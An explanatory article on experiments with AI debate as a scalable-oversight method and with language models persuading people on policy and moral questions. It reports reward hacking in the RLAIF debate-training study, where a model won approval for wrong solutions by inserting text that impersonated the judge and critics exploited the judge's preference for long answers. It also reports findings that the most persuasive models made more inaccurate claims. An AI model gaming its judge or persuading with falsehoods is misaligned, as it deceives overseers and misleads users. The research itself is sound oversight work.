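# Language model persuasion and debate experiments on moral and policy questions

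## Persuasion, debate and questions without an answer key

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write an argument for almost any position. Researchers run experiments to find out how these arguments affect people's opinions, and whether someone who hears two models argue can tell which one is right. The experiments have two basic designs. In one-sided persuasion, a model argues for a single position in an essay or a conversation, and the researchers record participants' opinions before and after. In an AI debate, two models (the debaters) argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another model, picks one.

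The main result of a one-sided experiment is the persuasion effect, the average change in opinion that an argument causes, compared with a control group that did not receive it. In an invented example, support for a higher minimum wage rises by 6 points on a 100-point scale among people who talked with a model arguing for it, and by 1 point among people who talked with the model about something else, so the persuasion effect is 5 points. Researchers can calculate this effect without knowing whether the minimum wage should go up, and it does not show whether the argument was sound.

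AI debate has the more ambitious aim of getting correct answers from models that know more than the judge. It is one approach to scalable oversight, in which people or weaker models supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers. A rater who cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one will reward both, so the model learns to give plausible answers whether or not they are correct.

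### The 2018 debate proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models to play a zero-sum debate game. Two debaters see a question and each state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

Irving and colleagues give the example of deciding where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears everything there is to say about the two places, because the debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments. If both debaters choose their strongest move at every step, the judge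 needs to assess only the point where the path ends. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, in which a novice cannot evaluate a champion's move but can count the score once two champions have finished the game.

They supported the intuition with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. In the analogy, the human judge is replaced by an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question $q$. If one model offers an answer $x$ and $H$ checks it, the pair can settle whether any $x$ passes the check, written $\exists x\, H(q,x)$. Problems of this kind make up the class NP. If an opponent can reply with $y$, the first model wins only if it can find an $x$ that survives every possible reply, written $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, and this covers a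 larger class of problems. Each further round adds another quantifier. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

So in theory a weak judge can supervise vastly stronger debaters. But the theory assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The second assumption is a problem because an honest debater in the original scheme might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps to make its case. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents new versions of the game in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many.

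With human judges, the proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This truth advantage assumption holds that, other things equal, the correct side of an argument is easier to defend convincingly. They consider it an empirical question whether the assumption is true in a given setting, and their own test of it was small. Two programs disagreed about which handwritten digit an image showed, and between them revealed six pixels to a third program acting as judge. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels.

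Irving and colleagues also doubted that such results would carry over to ethics. They wrote that someone could easily accept that debate works for telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs but remain sceptical about complex moral questions, because an argument may fail to move a judge whose first moral reaction is wrong. They worried too about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other may have no reply that works. They therefore proposed experiments with human judges on value judgements, including moral questions on which the judge is biased, and thought researchers could start before models learned to hold a general conversation.

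### The record on questions with an answer key

Most researchers began with questions that do have an answer key, an independent record of the correct answers against which they can score a judge's verdicts. The early experiments used hard multiple-choice questions about long stories, and debate did not help people answer them. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave online workers 90 seconds with a story and, in some conditions, human-written arguments for a correct and an incorrect answer. Short extracts from the story made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not. One possible explanation was that the two sides had not answered each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension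 Questions*. Under the simpler of two payment schemes, judges got about 72% of the questions right with arguments and 75% without.

The first clear success came when the judge could not see the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited mostly student debaters from New York University, gave them science fiction stories, and let them show the judge short verified quotations. They also introduced the usual comparison for debate, consultancy, in which a single debater (the consultant) argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, to imitate the worst case of training on human ratings. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to ordinary chatbot use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Judges chose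 correctly in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead, they chose correctly in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. That difference was not detectable, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers and at finding useful quotations.

Better models changed that in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used the same kind of story and again hid it from the judge. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help; model judges reached 76%, 54% and 48%. The paper also provides the best early evidence for a truth advantage. A given model won more often when it defended the correct answer, and the margin grew as the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments. In consultancy, the same selection made judges less accurate.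 But the debaters had a tool that certified their quotations, and Khan and colleagues warn that without it a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

The measured benefit of debate also depends on what it is compared with. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with models in every role. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Compared with a judge model answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and gave little or no advantage otherwise. They acknowledge that consultancy is a weak baseline, since the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found something similar with models they had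 trained to debate. On harder questions, judges scored 65.7% with debate, 56.7% with an ordinary consultancy and 62.0% with two independent consultants. Much of the benefit may therefore come from hearing both sides, and less from the exchange between them.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, where a critic could agree or disagree with another model's solution. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs is a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues present the pattern as a hypothesis about when a critic helps. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026),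 a cooperative procedure gave weaker model judges higher accuracy than debate in 10 of 12 conditions.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments as topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief. The accuracy of human judges rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no improvement. Results for model judges were mixed, and some became less accurate.

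The 2018 proposal was about training, and the strongest test of debate as a training method is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Trained alone, the model learned to win approval for wrong solutions, for example by inserting text that impersonated the judge. When they trained a critic alongside it, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Early versions with no length limit on critics did not show this gain, because the critics won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. This is an example of judge hacking, which means winning through a judge's errors or biases instead of through the better case. Limiting critics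 to 150 words or fewer kept it under control. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the results transfer to subjects without a verifiable answer, and they caution that value judgements may behave differently.

### Factual, policy and value questions

"Does raising the minimum wage reduce employment?" is a factual question, even though economists disagree about it. Once an experimenter specifies the place, the size of the increase and the period, the increase either reduced employment or did not. Good enough evidence could provide the answer key, and a judge who has not seen that evidence can still be right or wrong.

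"Should the government raise the minimum wage?" is a policy question. The answer depends partly on how the increase would affect employment and partly on how to weigh higher pay for many workers against lost work for a few. Two people who accept the same employment forecast can still vote differently without either making a statistical error. "Is it fair to make employers pay more than they and a worker would have agreed on?" is a value question, and even a complete forecast would not resolve most of the disagreement about it. Philosophers dispute whether such questions have correct answers. The experimenter does not have to take a side, because even if a correct answer exists, nobody has an independent record of it.

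Judge accuracy over $N$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{v_i = k_i\},$$

where $v_i$ is the judge's verdict on question $i$, $k_i$ is the entry in the answer key, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For the jobs question an experimenter can, with effort, supply $k_i$. For the policy and value questions there is nothing to put there. One could substitute the majority view in a survey, but the formula would then measure agreement with the majority. What remains computable is the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater or side. It requires only the verdicts, and a skilled advocate of a bad policy can have a high one.

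Without an answer key, the truth advantage also becomes harder to test. In experiments with a key, "lying" means defending the answer that the key marks as wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), who staged debates on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, object that a liar must also believe the claim to be false. A debater that sincerely holds a mistaken view might argue for it as well as an honest opponent argues for the truth, so the judge could not rely on lying being harder. On a moral question, researchers can at most compare how well a model argues for and against the position it otherwise favours.

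The reading experiments also had advantages that policy questions lack. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study knew nothing about the stories, and in 91% of debates they began with a confidence between 45% and 55% in either answer, whereas most adults already have some opinion on the minimum wage. When a question about a story was ambiguous, judges could consider which answer the question's writer had probably marked as correct. A certified quotation could often expose a false claim about a story, but no quotation can show that a wage is fair. Debates on contested factual claims, for example about climate change, fall in between because there is still an answer key, but judges may already have strong views.

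Suppose a research team stages 100 AI debates on whether to raise the minimum wage, and the judges side with "raise it" in 70 of them. The case for raising it may be stronger. But the model may also write better for that side, most of the judges may have favoured an increase beforehand, or the debater who argued for it may have had the last word each time. The researchers have to rule out competing explanations in advance through how they choose and word the questions, measure opinion, structure the debate and select judges. Readers then have to work out which explanations the team ruled out and whether the result still supports its claim.

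## Choosing questions and measuring changes of opinion

Before recruiting anyone, a research team has to decide which questions to ask, how participants will answer them, and what the control group will do while the others hear the argument. Two teams that decide differently can report quite different persuasion effects for the same model.

### Choosing the questions

The simplest option is to use a few prominent issues. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used two: whether the United States should raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and whether state colleges should charge immigrants without legal status the lower tuition fees that residents pay. Their first experiment had almost 13,000 participants, so using only two issues left about 500 people for each combination of issue, model and type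 of instruction. That was enough to compare four models. However, the results may be specific to those issues. In a second experiment, the models were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal position, and Chen and colleagues could not rule out that this resulted from their choice of issues.

A large question set reduces that risk. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 707 political stances on British adults. They took the first 10 from opinion polls, choosing stances with moderate public support and a balance of liberal and conservative positions. For the rest, they collected 611 topics from the polling company YouGov's website and used GPT-4o to remove unsuitable ones, which left 384. GPT-4o also wrote 360 new stances, two liberal and two conservative for each of 90 sub-topics. The researchers then read all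 744 and discarded the unclear or awkward ones.

Spreading participants over many stances gives a good estimate of the average effect across British politics, but a poor one for any single issue. The second and third experiments had roughly 70 participants per stance, divided among many different models and instructions. The model wrote equal numbers of liberal and conservative stances, but one set may be easier to defend than the other.

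Researchers who study moral judgement often use constructed dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save five. The experimenter decides all the facts, so participants cannot disagree about whether the action would work, and few of them arrive with a rehearsed opinion. Researchers can also score general inclinations. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports changes in deontological inclination, the tendency to judge acts by duties and rules, and utilitarian inclination, the tendency to judge them by their consequences. Changes in these scores may not extend to opinions on policy. For example, someone who becomes more utilitarian about an invented emergency may not change their mind about the minimum wage.

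### Rating scales and control groups

In most of the large studies, participants rate their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three such ratings for each issue to cancel some of the random error in each answer. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent, used the same kind of three-item average. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of items move together and has a maximum of 1, was 0.90 for its items before the conversation and 0.92 after it.

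Chen and colleagues used a single five-point item for each issue, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then recoded the answers as yes or no, so on the tuition question any degree of support counted as 1, and opposition or indifference counted as 0. The recoded result is easy to understand because it is the share of people who end up on one side. But it misses a lot of movement. For example, a participant who goes from strong opposition to indifference is counted as 0 both times.

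Some studies measure a proxy for opinion change, such as participants' ratings of how persuasive a message seems, rather than opinion change itself. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to October 2025, distinguishes such proxies from direct outcomes, such as changed attitudes and actions. Attitudes are also an imperfect guide to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and actions, such as signing petitions and donating, and later work by some of the same researchers cites it as evidence that effects on attitudes and effects on actions can be uncorrelated.

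The control group shows how much opinions would have changed without the argument. If its members do nothing between the two ratings, the treated group differs from them in more than having read an argument, because it has also spent ten minutes longer on the survey and chatted with an AI system. Chen and colleagues showed most of their control group an unrelated 30-second video. In the minimum wage part of the first experiment, some control participants saw only a blank page because a campaign video meant to form a separate condition had failed to load. The treated participants' conversations had a median length of seven turns.

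An active control is a closer match, because the control group has a conversation of similar length on an unrelated subject. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which tests whether conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, control participants talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats versus dogs. Using three subjects makes the result less dependent on any one of them, which matters because a conversation about the medical system could affect belief in a medical conspiracy theory.

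Even with an active control, some treated participants might change their opinions because they spent the conversation thinking about the minimum wage and putting their own views into words, rather than because the model persuaded them. To separate this effect from that of the argument, researchers would need another group that discusses the same issue with a neutral model.

### Calculating the persuasion effect

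Let $\bar{T}_0$ and $\bar{T}_1$ be the treated group's average ratings before and after the conversation, and $\bar{C}_0$ and $\bar{C}_1$ the control group's. The persuasion effect is

$$(\bar{T}_1 - \bar{T}_0) - (\bar{C}_1 - \bar{C}_0).$$

Suppose average agreement with a higher minimum wage rises from 45 to 56 in the treated group and from 45 to 47 in the control group. The effect is $(56-45)-(47-45) = 9$ points. Without the control group, the estimate would be 11 points.

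Different participants would have produced a slightly different number. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, and there are 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval is

$$9 \pm 1.96 \times 20\sqrt{\frac{1}{500}+\frac{1}{500}} \approx 9 \pm 2.5,$$

or about 6.5 to 11.5. The figure of 20 is realistic. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), ratings had a standard deviation of 25.7 before the conversation and 27.1 after it. If the correlation between people's first and second ratings is 0.7, their changes have a standard deviation of about 20.

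If the team asked for ratings only after the conversation, it would have to calculate the interval from the full spread of 27.1 points, and the interval would widen to about 5.6 to 12.4. This is the main reason for asking twice. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) cites an estimate that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 1,000 participants with a single measurement, but only 200 to 600 with a measurement before and after.

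Researchers usually estimate the effect with a regression, a statistical model that predicts the second rating from the first rating and the group. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, also included the issue and the number of conversations each participant had already had as predictors. Their model accounted for some persuaders being better than others and for many participants taking part several times. The effect is the difference in second ratings between treated and control participants who are alike on the other predictors.

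Asking the same question twice can distort results, because participants may stick to their first answer to seem consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, found little or no distortion across six studies. Jordan and colleagues tested this again with 13,163 people, running six well-known experiments in each of three samples. In 16 of the 18 comparisons, the effect was smaller when participants had answered beforehand, although most of the individual differences were not statistically significant. In one sample, learning how little the United States spends on foreign aid raised support for it by 11.1% of the scale among people asked only afterwards, and by 6.8% among people also asked beforehand. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most cases, since the gain in precision usually outweighs the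 bias. That advice depends on the extra questions not driving participants away. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that earlier work had taken this for granted.

### Why numbers from different papers are hard to compare

A paper can report the 9-point effect in the example as several other numbers. The table assumes that ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25.7, which is only roughly true of a scale with fixed ends.

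| How the paper expresses the effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the 0–100 scale | 11 − 2 | 9 points |
| Standard deviations of the first ratings | 9 ÷ 25.7 | 0.35 |
| Standard deviations of individual changes | 9 ÷ 20 | 0.45 |
| Share of people above 50, if both groups start at 45 | 59% − 45% | 14 percentage points |
| Share of people above 50, if both groups start at 75 | 92% − 85% | 7 percentage points |

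The last two rows differ because a yes-or-no measure counts only the people whose support crosses 50. When average support starts at 75, most people are already above 50, so a further increase doesn't change their answer.

The choice of measure also affected the results of Chen and colleagues' first experiment. On the five-point scale, the models moved opinion by 0.569 points on college tuition and 0.519 points on the minimum wage, which is 9% less. When answers were recoded as yes or no, the effects were 20.3 and 13.6 percentage points, a difference of a third. Recoding also reversed the order of two models on the minimum wage. GPT-4.1 was more persuasive than Grok 4 on the five-point scale (0.518 against 0.460 points) but less persuasive on the yes-or-no measure (11.7 against 12.7 percentage points).

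The studies are also harder to compare because they use "percentage points" for different things. Both Hackenburg studies use the term for movement along the 0–100 scale, while in Chen and colleagues' results a percentage point is one person in a hundred changing sides. The five-point scale has four steps, so a movement of 0.569 covers about 14% of its length, and the fairest match for the 20.3 in Chen and colleagues' study is a 14-point effect in one of the Hackenburg studies. Even then, the two studies differ in country, issues and control group. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) uses another unit, an index of proportional change in the direction the chatbot was arguing for, which readers cannot convert into the others without the original ratings.

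### Participants who guess the aim

A participant who has spent ten minutes with a chatbot that praises a higher minimum wage can easily guess what the researchers are testing. Some participants may raise their rating of the policy to be helpful, without having changed their minds. Psychologists and economists call this an experimenter demand effect. An active control, in which participants talk with the chatbot about an unrelated topic such as cats, does not remove the effect, because those participants get no hint about which way to change their ratings.

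Researchers can estimate how much this pressure matters by creating it deliberately, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) proposed in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. Suppose they tell some participants that they hope for high ratings and others that they hope for low ones. The average ratings are 58 and 54 respectively in the treated group, and 48 and 46 in the control group. The smallest effect consistent with these numbers is 54 − 48 = 6 points, and the largest is 58 − 46 = 12. If demand effects explained the whole result, the lower figure would be close to zero or negative.

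The general evidence on demand effects is reassuring. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) tested for them in five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants, and argues that online surveys are robust to them. A post on a statistics blog, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), suggests that this may be because people who barely read the questions will not work out what the researcher wants. A recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

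Most of this work does not concern long conversations with a chatbot that is openly trying to persuade, where inattention is a less plausible defence. But awareness may also make the measured effects smaller. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling participants about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. In Jordan and colleagues' experiments, asking for an opinion beforehand mostly made effects smaller. If the wish to please were strong, it should have made them larger, since it draws attention to what the researchers are measuring.

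### Too little room on the scale

Someone who rates a policy at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, however good the argument. If many participants start near the top, a strong argument will look weak. This is a ceiling effect, and the same problem at the bottom of the scale is a floor effect. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) chose their first 10 stances partly to avoid both.

If participants lack room to move further up the rating scale, the measured effect should shrink as initial agreement rises. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI persuaders beat human ones by 8.7 points among participants at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, and by 3.7 points among those at the 75th. They say that this may partly reflect the lack of room. People who already agree may also have less to learn from the arguments, and the two explanations cannot be separated using the ratings alone.

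Ceiling effects are especially likely on prominent issues. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, participants' initial support for a higher minimum wage averaged about 4.15 out of 5. The models argued against the increase, so average support could fall by more than three points, whereas a model arguing for it could have raised support by less than one. In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues assigned each participant a model that argued against their existing view. This gave everyone room to move, but the people who heard arguments for the policy were no longer comparable with those who heard arguments against it.

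### Participants who drop out

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they can stop being comparable if people leave for different reasons. A participant irritated by the chatbot's argument may close the window before giving a second rating. The treated group then loses some of the people the chatbot failed to persuade, and its average rises.

Usually, few participants drop out between being assigned to a group and giving a final rating. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% did, with some evidence that the rate varied between conditions. The researchers repeated their analysis as if everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results stayed the same.

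The imbalance was clearer in Chen and colleagues' study, where final answers were missing for 1.4% to 2.0% of participants in the chatbot groups and 0.25% in the control group. If every missing participant had given the least favourable answer, a yes-or-no effect would fall by only about 2 percentage points. That hardly matters for an effect of 20 points, but it could create or hide a difference of 1 or 2 points between models.

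In two of the 2026 study's four experiments, a smaller share of participants dropped out when the persuader was an AI system than when it was a person. The team checked its results with Lee bounds, a method in which researchers remove participants from the group with more complete data until the completion rates match. They do this once by removing those with the highest final ratings and once by removing those with the lowest, which gives a lower and an upper limit for the difference between the groups. AI systems were more persuasive than people even at the lower limit.

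### How long the effects last

In most studies, participants give the second rating within minutes of the conversation. Follow-up surveys show that much of the effect disappears, but how much depends on the outcome measured and how long researchers wait.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) gave Democrats a five-minute chat with a bot about how Republicans think about environmental policy. An active control group chatted about cats and dogs. The political chat made participants feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect had faded a week later, when it was about 0.15 standard deviations.

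For policy opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In the 2026 study, researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after they had discussed British policies with an AI system or a person, and 2,782 of them rated the issues again. The effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A separate experiment on charitable giving found no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

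Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattention and a wish to please the researchers do not easily explain effects that last for months. This is a good argument for the 1.9 points that lasted, but a weaker one for the 11 points that did not, because real changes of opinion that later reversed would leave the same pattern as answers that participants gave only to be helpful.

Two studies of moral judgement report more durable effects, but over only two weeks and with fewer people. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, a model with a deontological outlook made participants more deontological, but some of this shift had faded two weeks later. A model with a utilitarian outlook also shifted its participants, with no significant fading ($p = 0.116$). That comparison included about 64 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate decline.

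*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports a gap between the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one of 0.107 on the index immediately after the conversation and 0.128 two weeks later. The later comparison rests on about 45 participants, after the researchers removed two outliers, and is barely statistically significant ($p = 0.043$). It is better evidence that some effect remained than that the effect grew, or that changes in moral opinions last longer than changes in political ones.

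## How far one-sided AI arguments move policy opinions

A single message from a language model usually moves opinion on a policy by a few points. In the experiments in Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, some participants read an AI-written argument and others read a neutral text. The policies ranged from a public smoking ban to an assault weapons ban. The AI-written arguments typically moved support by 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as arguments written by ordinary people did.

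Conversations moved opinion more than written messages did in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political stances. Each participant had up to ten exchanges with a model that argued for one stance. They could stop after two and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more than the message did. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved it 3.6 points more.

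PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants met arguments against their own views in several styles, including one where a bot asked reflective questions so that people might convince themselves. Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring the argument to the reader nor turning it into a conversation did much better than a generic message, although established theories of persuasion predict that both should help. The researchers had used software to check that every style contained the same facts and claims. In the Hackenburg study, by contrast, the model could add new facts in every reply. Conversation may therefore persuade mainly because it leaves room for more information.

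### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model's size, its training for persuasion, its instructions, and the information it had about the participant. The table gives their main results. The starting effects differ because each comparison used a different set of models and conversations.

| Change | Effect without it | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 points | 1.6 points |
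| Automatic selection of the most persuasive reply, open models | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Automatic selection of the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 9.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 points | 0.4 points |

The estimate of how model size affects persuasion is most reliable for open models, which the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models, size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although both are thought to be the same size. GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger, moved it by 10.5. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text.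 OpenAI does not publish the details, so outsiders cannot tell which change made the newer version more persuasive.

The researchers also post-trained models themselves in two ways. First, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which produced no significant gain. Second, they used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a separate model that predicted how far each possible reply would move the participant's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

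The researchers compared eight strategies for instructing the model. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal experience.

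Personalisation had little effect in any form. Some models received the participant's initial rating and their reasons for it, and others were trained on data that also included age, gender, party and other characteristics. No version added more than 1 point. This effect is smaller than many warnings about AI persuasion would suggest, but the models had only short survey responses from each participant, which is much less information than a chatbot would have from months of someone's private conversations.

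### The number of factual claims

To explain these differences, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

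These figures do not prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but an instruction to use facts may also make a model sound more confident or write longer replies. The strength of the relationship is also very uncertain because the researchers compared only eight strategies. The correlation between claims and persuasion across them was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

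The more persuasive conditions tended to be less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a smaller set. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. But the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o when it was told to emphasise facts. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points in the open models.

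The researchers then estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalisation would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, it would move opinion by 26.5 points. With this combination, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims in the average condition, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is roughly 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims per conversation, instead of 5 and 1.

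The falsehoods may be a by-product of asking a model for as many facts as possible. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasion effect did not increase. This was a weak test because the instruction changed the model's accuracy only slightly. Greater accuracy also doesn't always reduce persuasion. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations made their claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same.

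Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether accuracy helps a model persuade. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. However, arguments for the conspiracies became much less persuasive when the researchers told the model to give only accurate information. Arguing for a false position seems to depend more on false claims than arguing for a true one does, but listeners do not reliably notice when a model makes such claims.

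### AI systems against expert human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study compared AI systems with people who had good reasons to do well. It covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, and the models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. In the political opinion experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policies by text message. The AI systems used the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in 2025.

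| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
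| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The tournament started with 1,154 people, and the researchers invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI systems. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the policy stances, which the other human persuaders then used. The best-placed persuaders could win up to £1,000. For each conversation, the debaters and tournament winners earned a bonus that depended on how they did relative to the AI systems. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the average for AI.

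The AI systems' lead over the debaters was 4.6 points in a statistical model that pooled three experiments, and 6.0 points when the researchers compared the debaters only with the AI systems in the same experiment. Both estimates are clearly above zero.

Among participants who had opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group of persuaders. Some people near the middle would have changed their answer when asked again, even without hearing an argument, so the difference between AI and human persuaders, 16.5 percentage points, is a better measure of the AI systems' effect.

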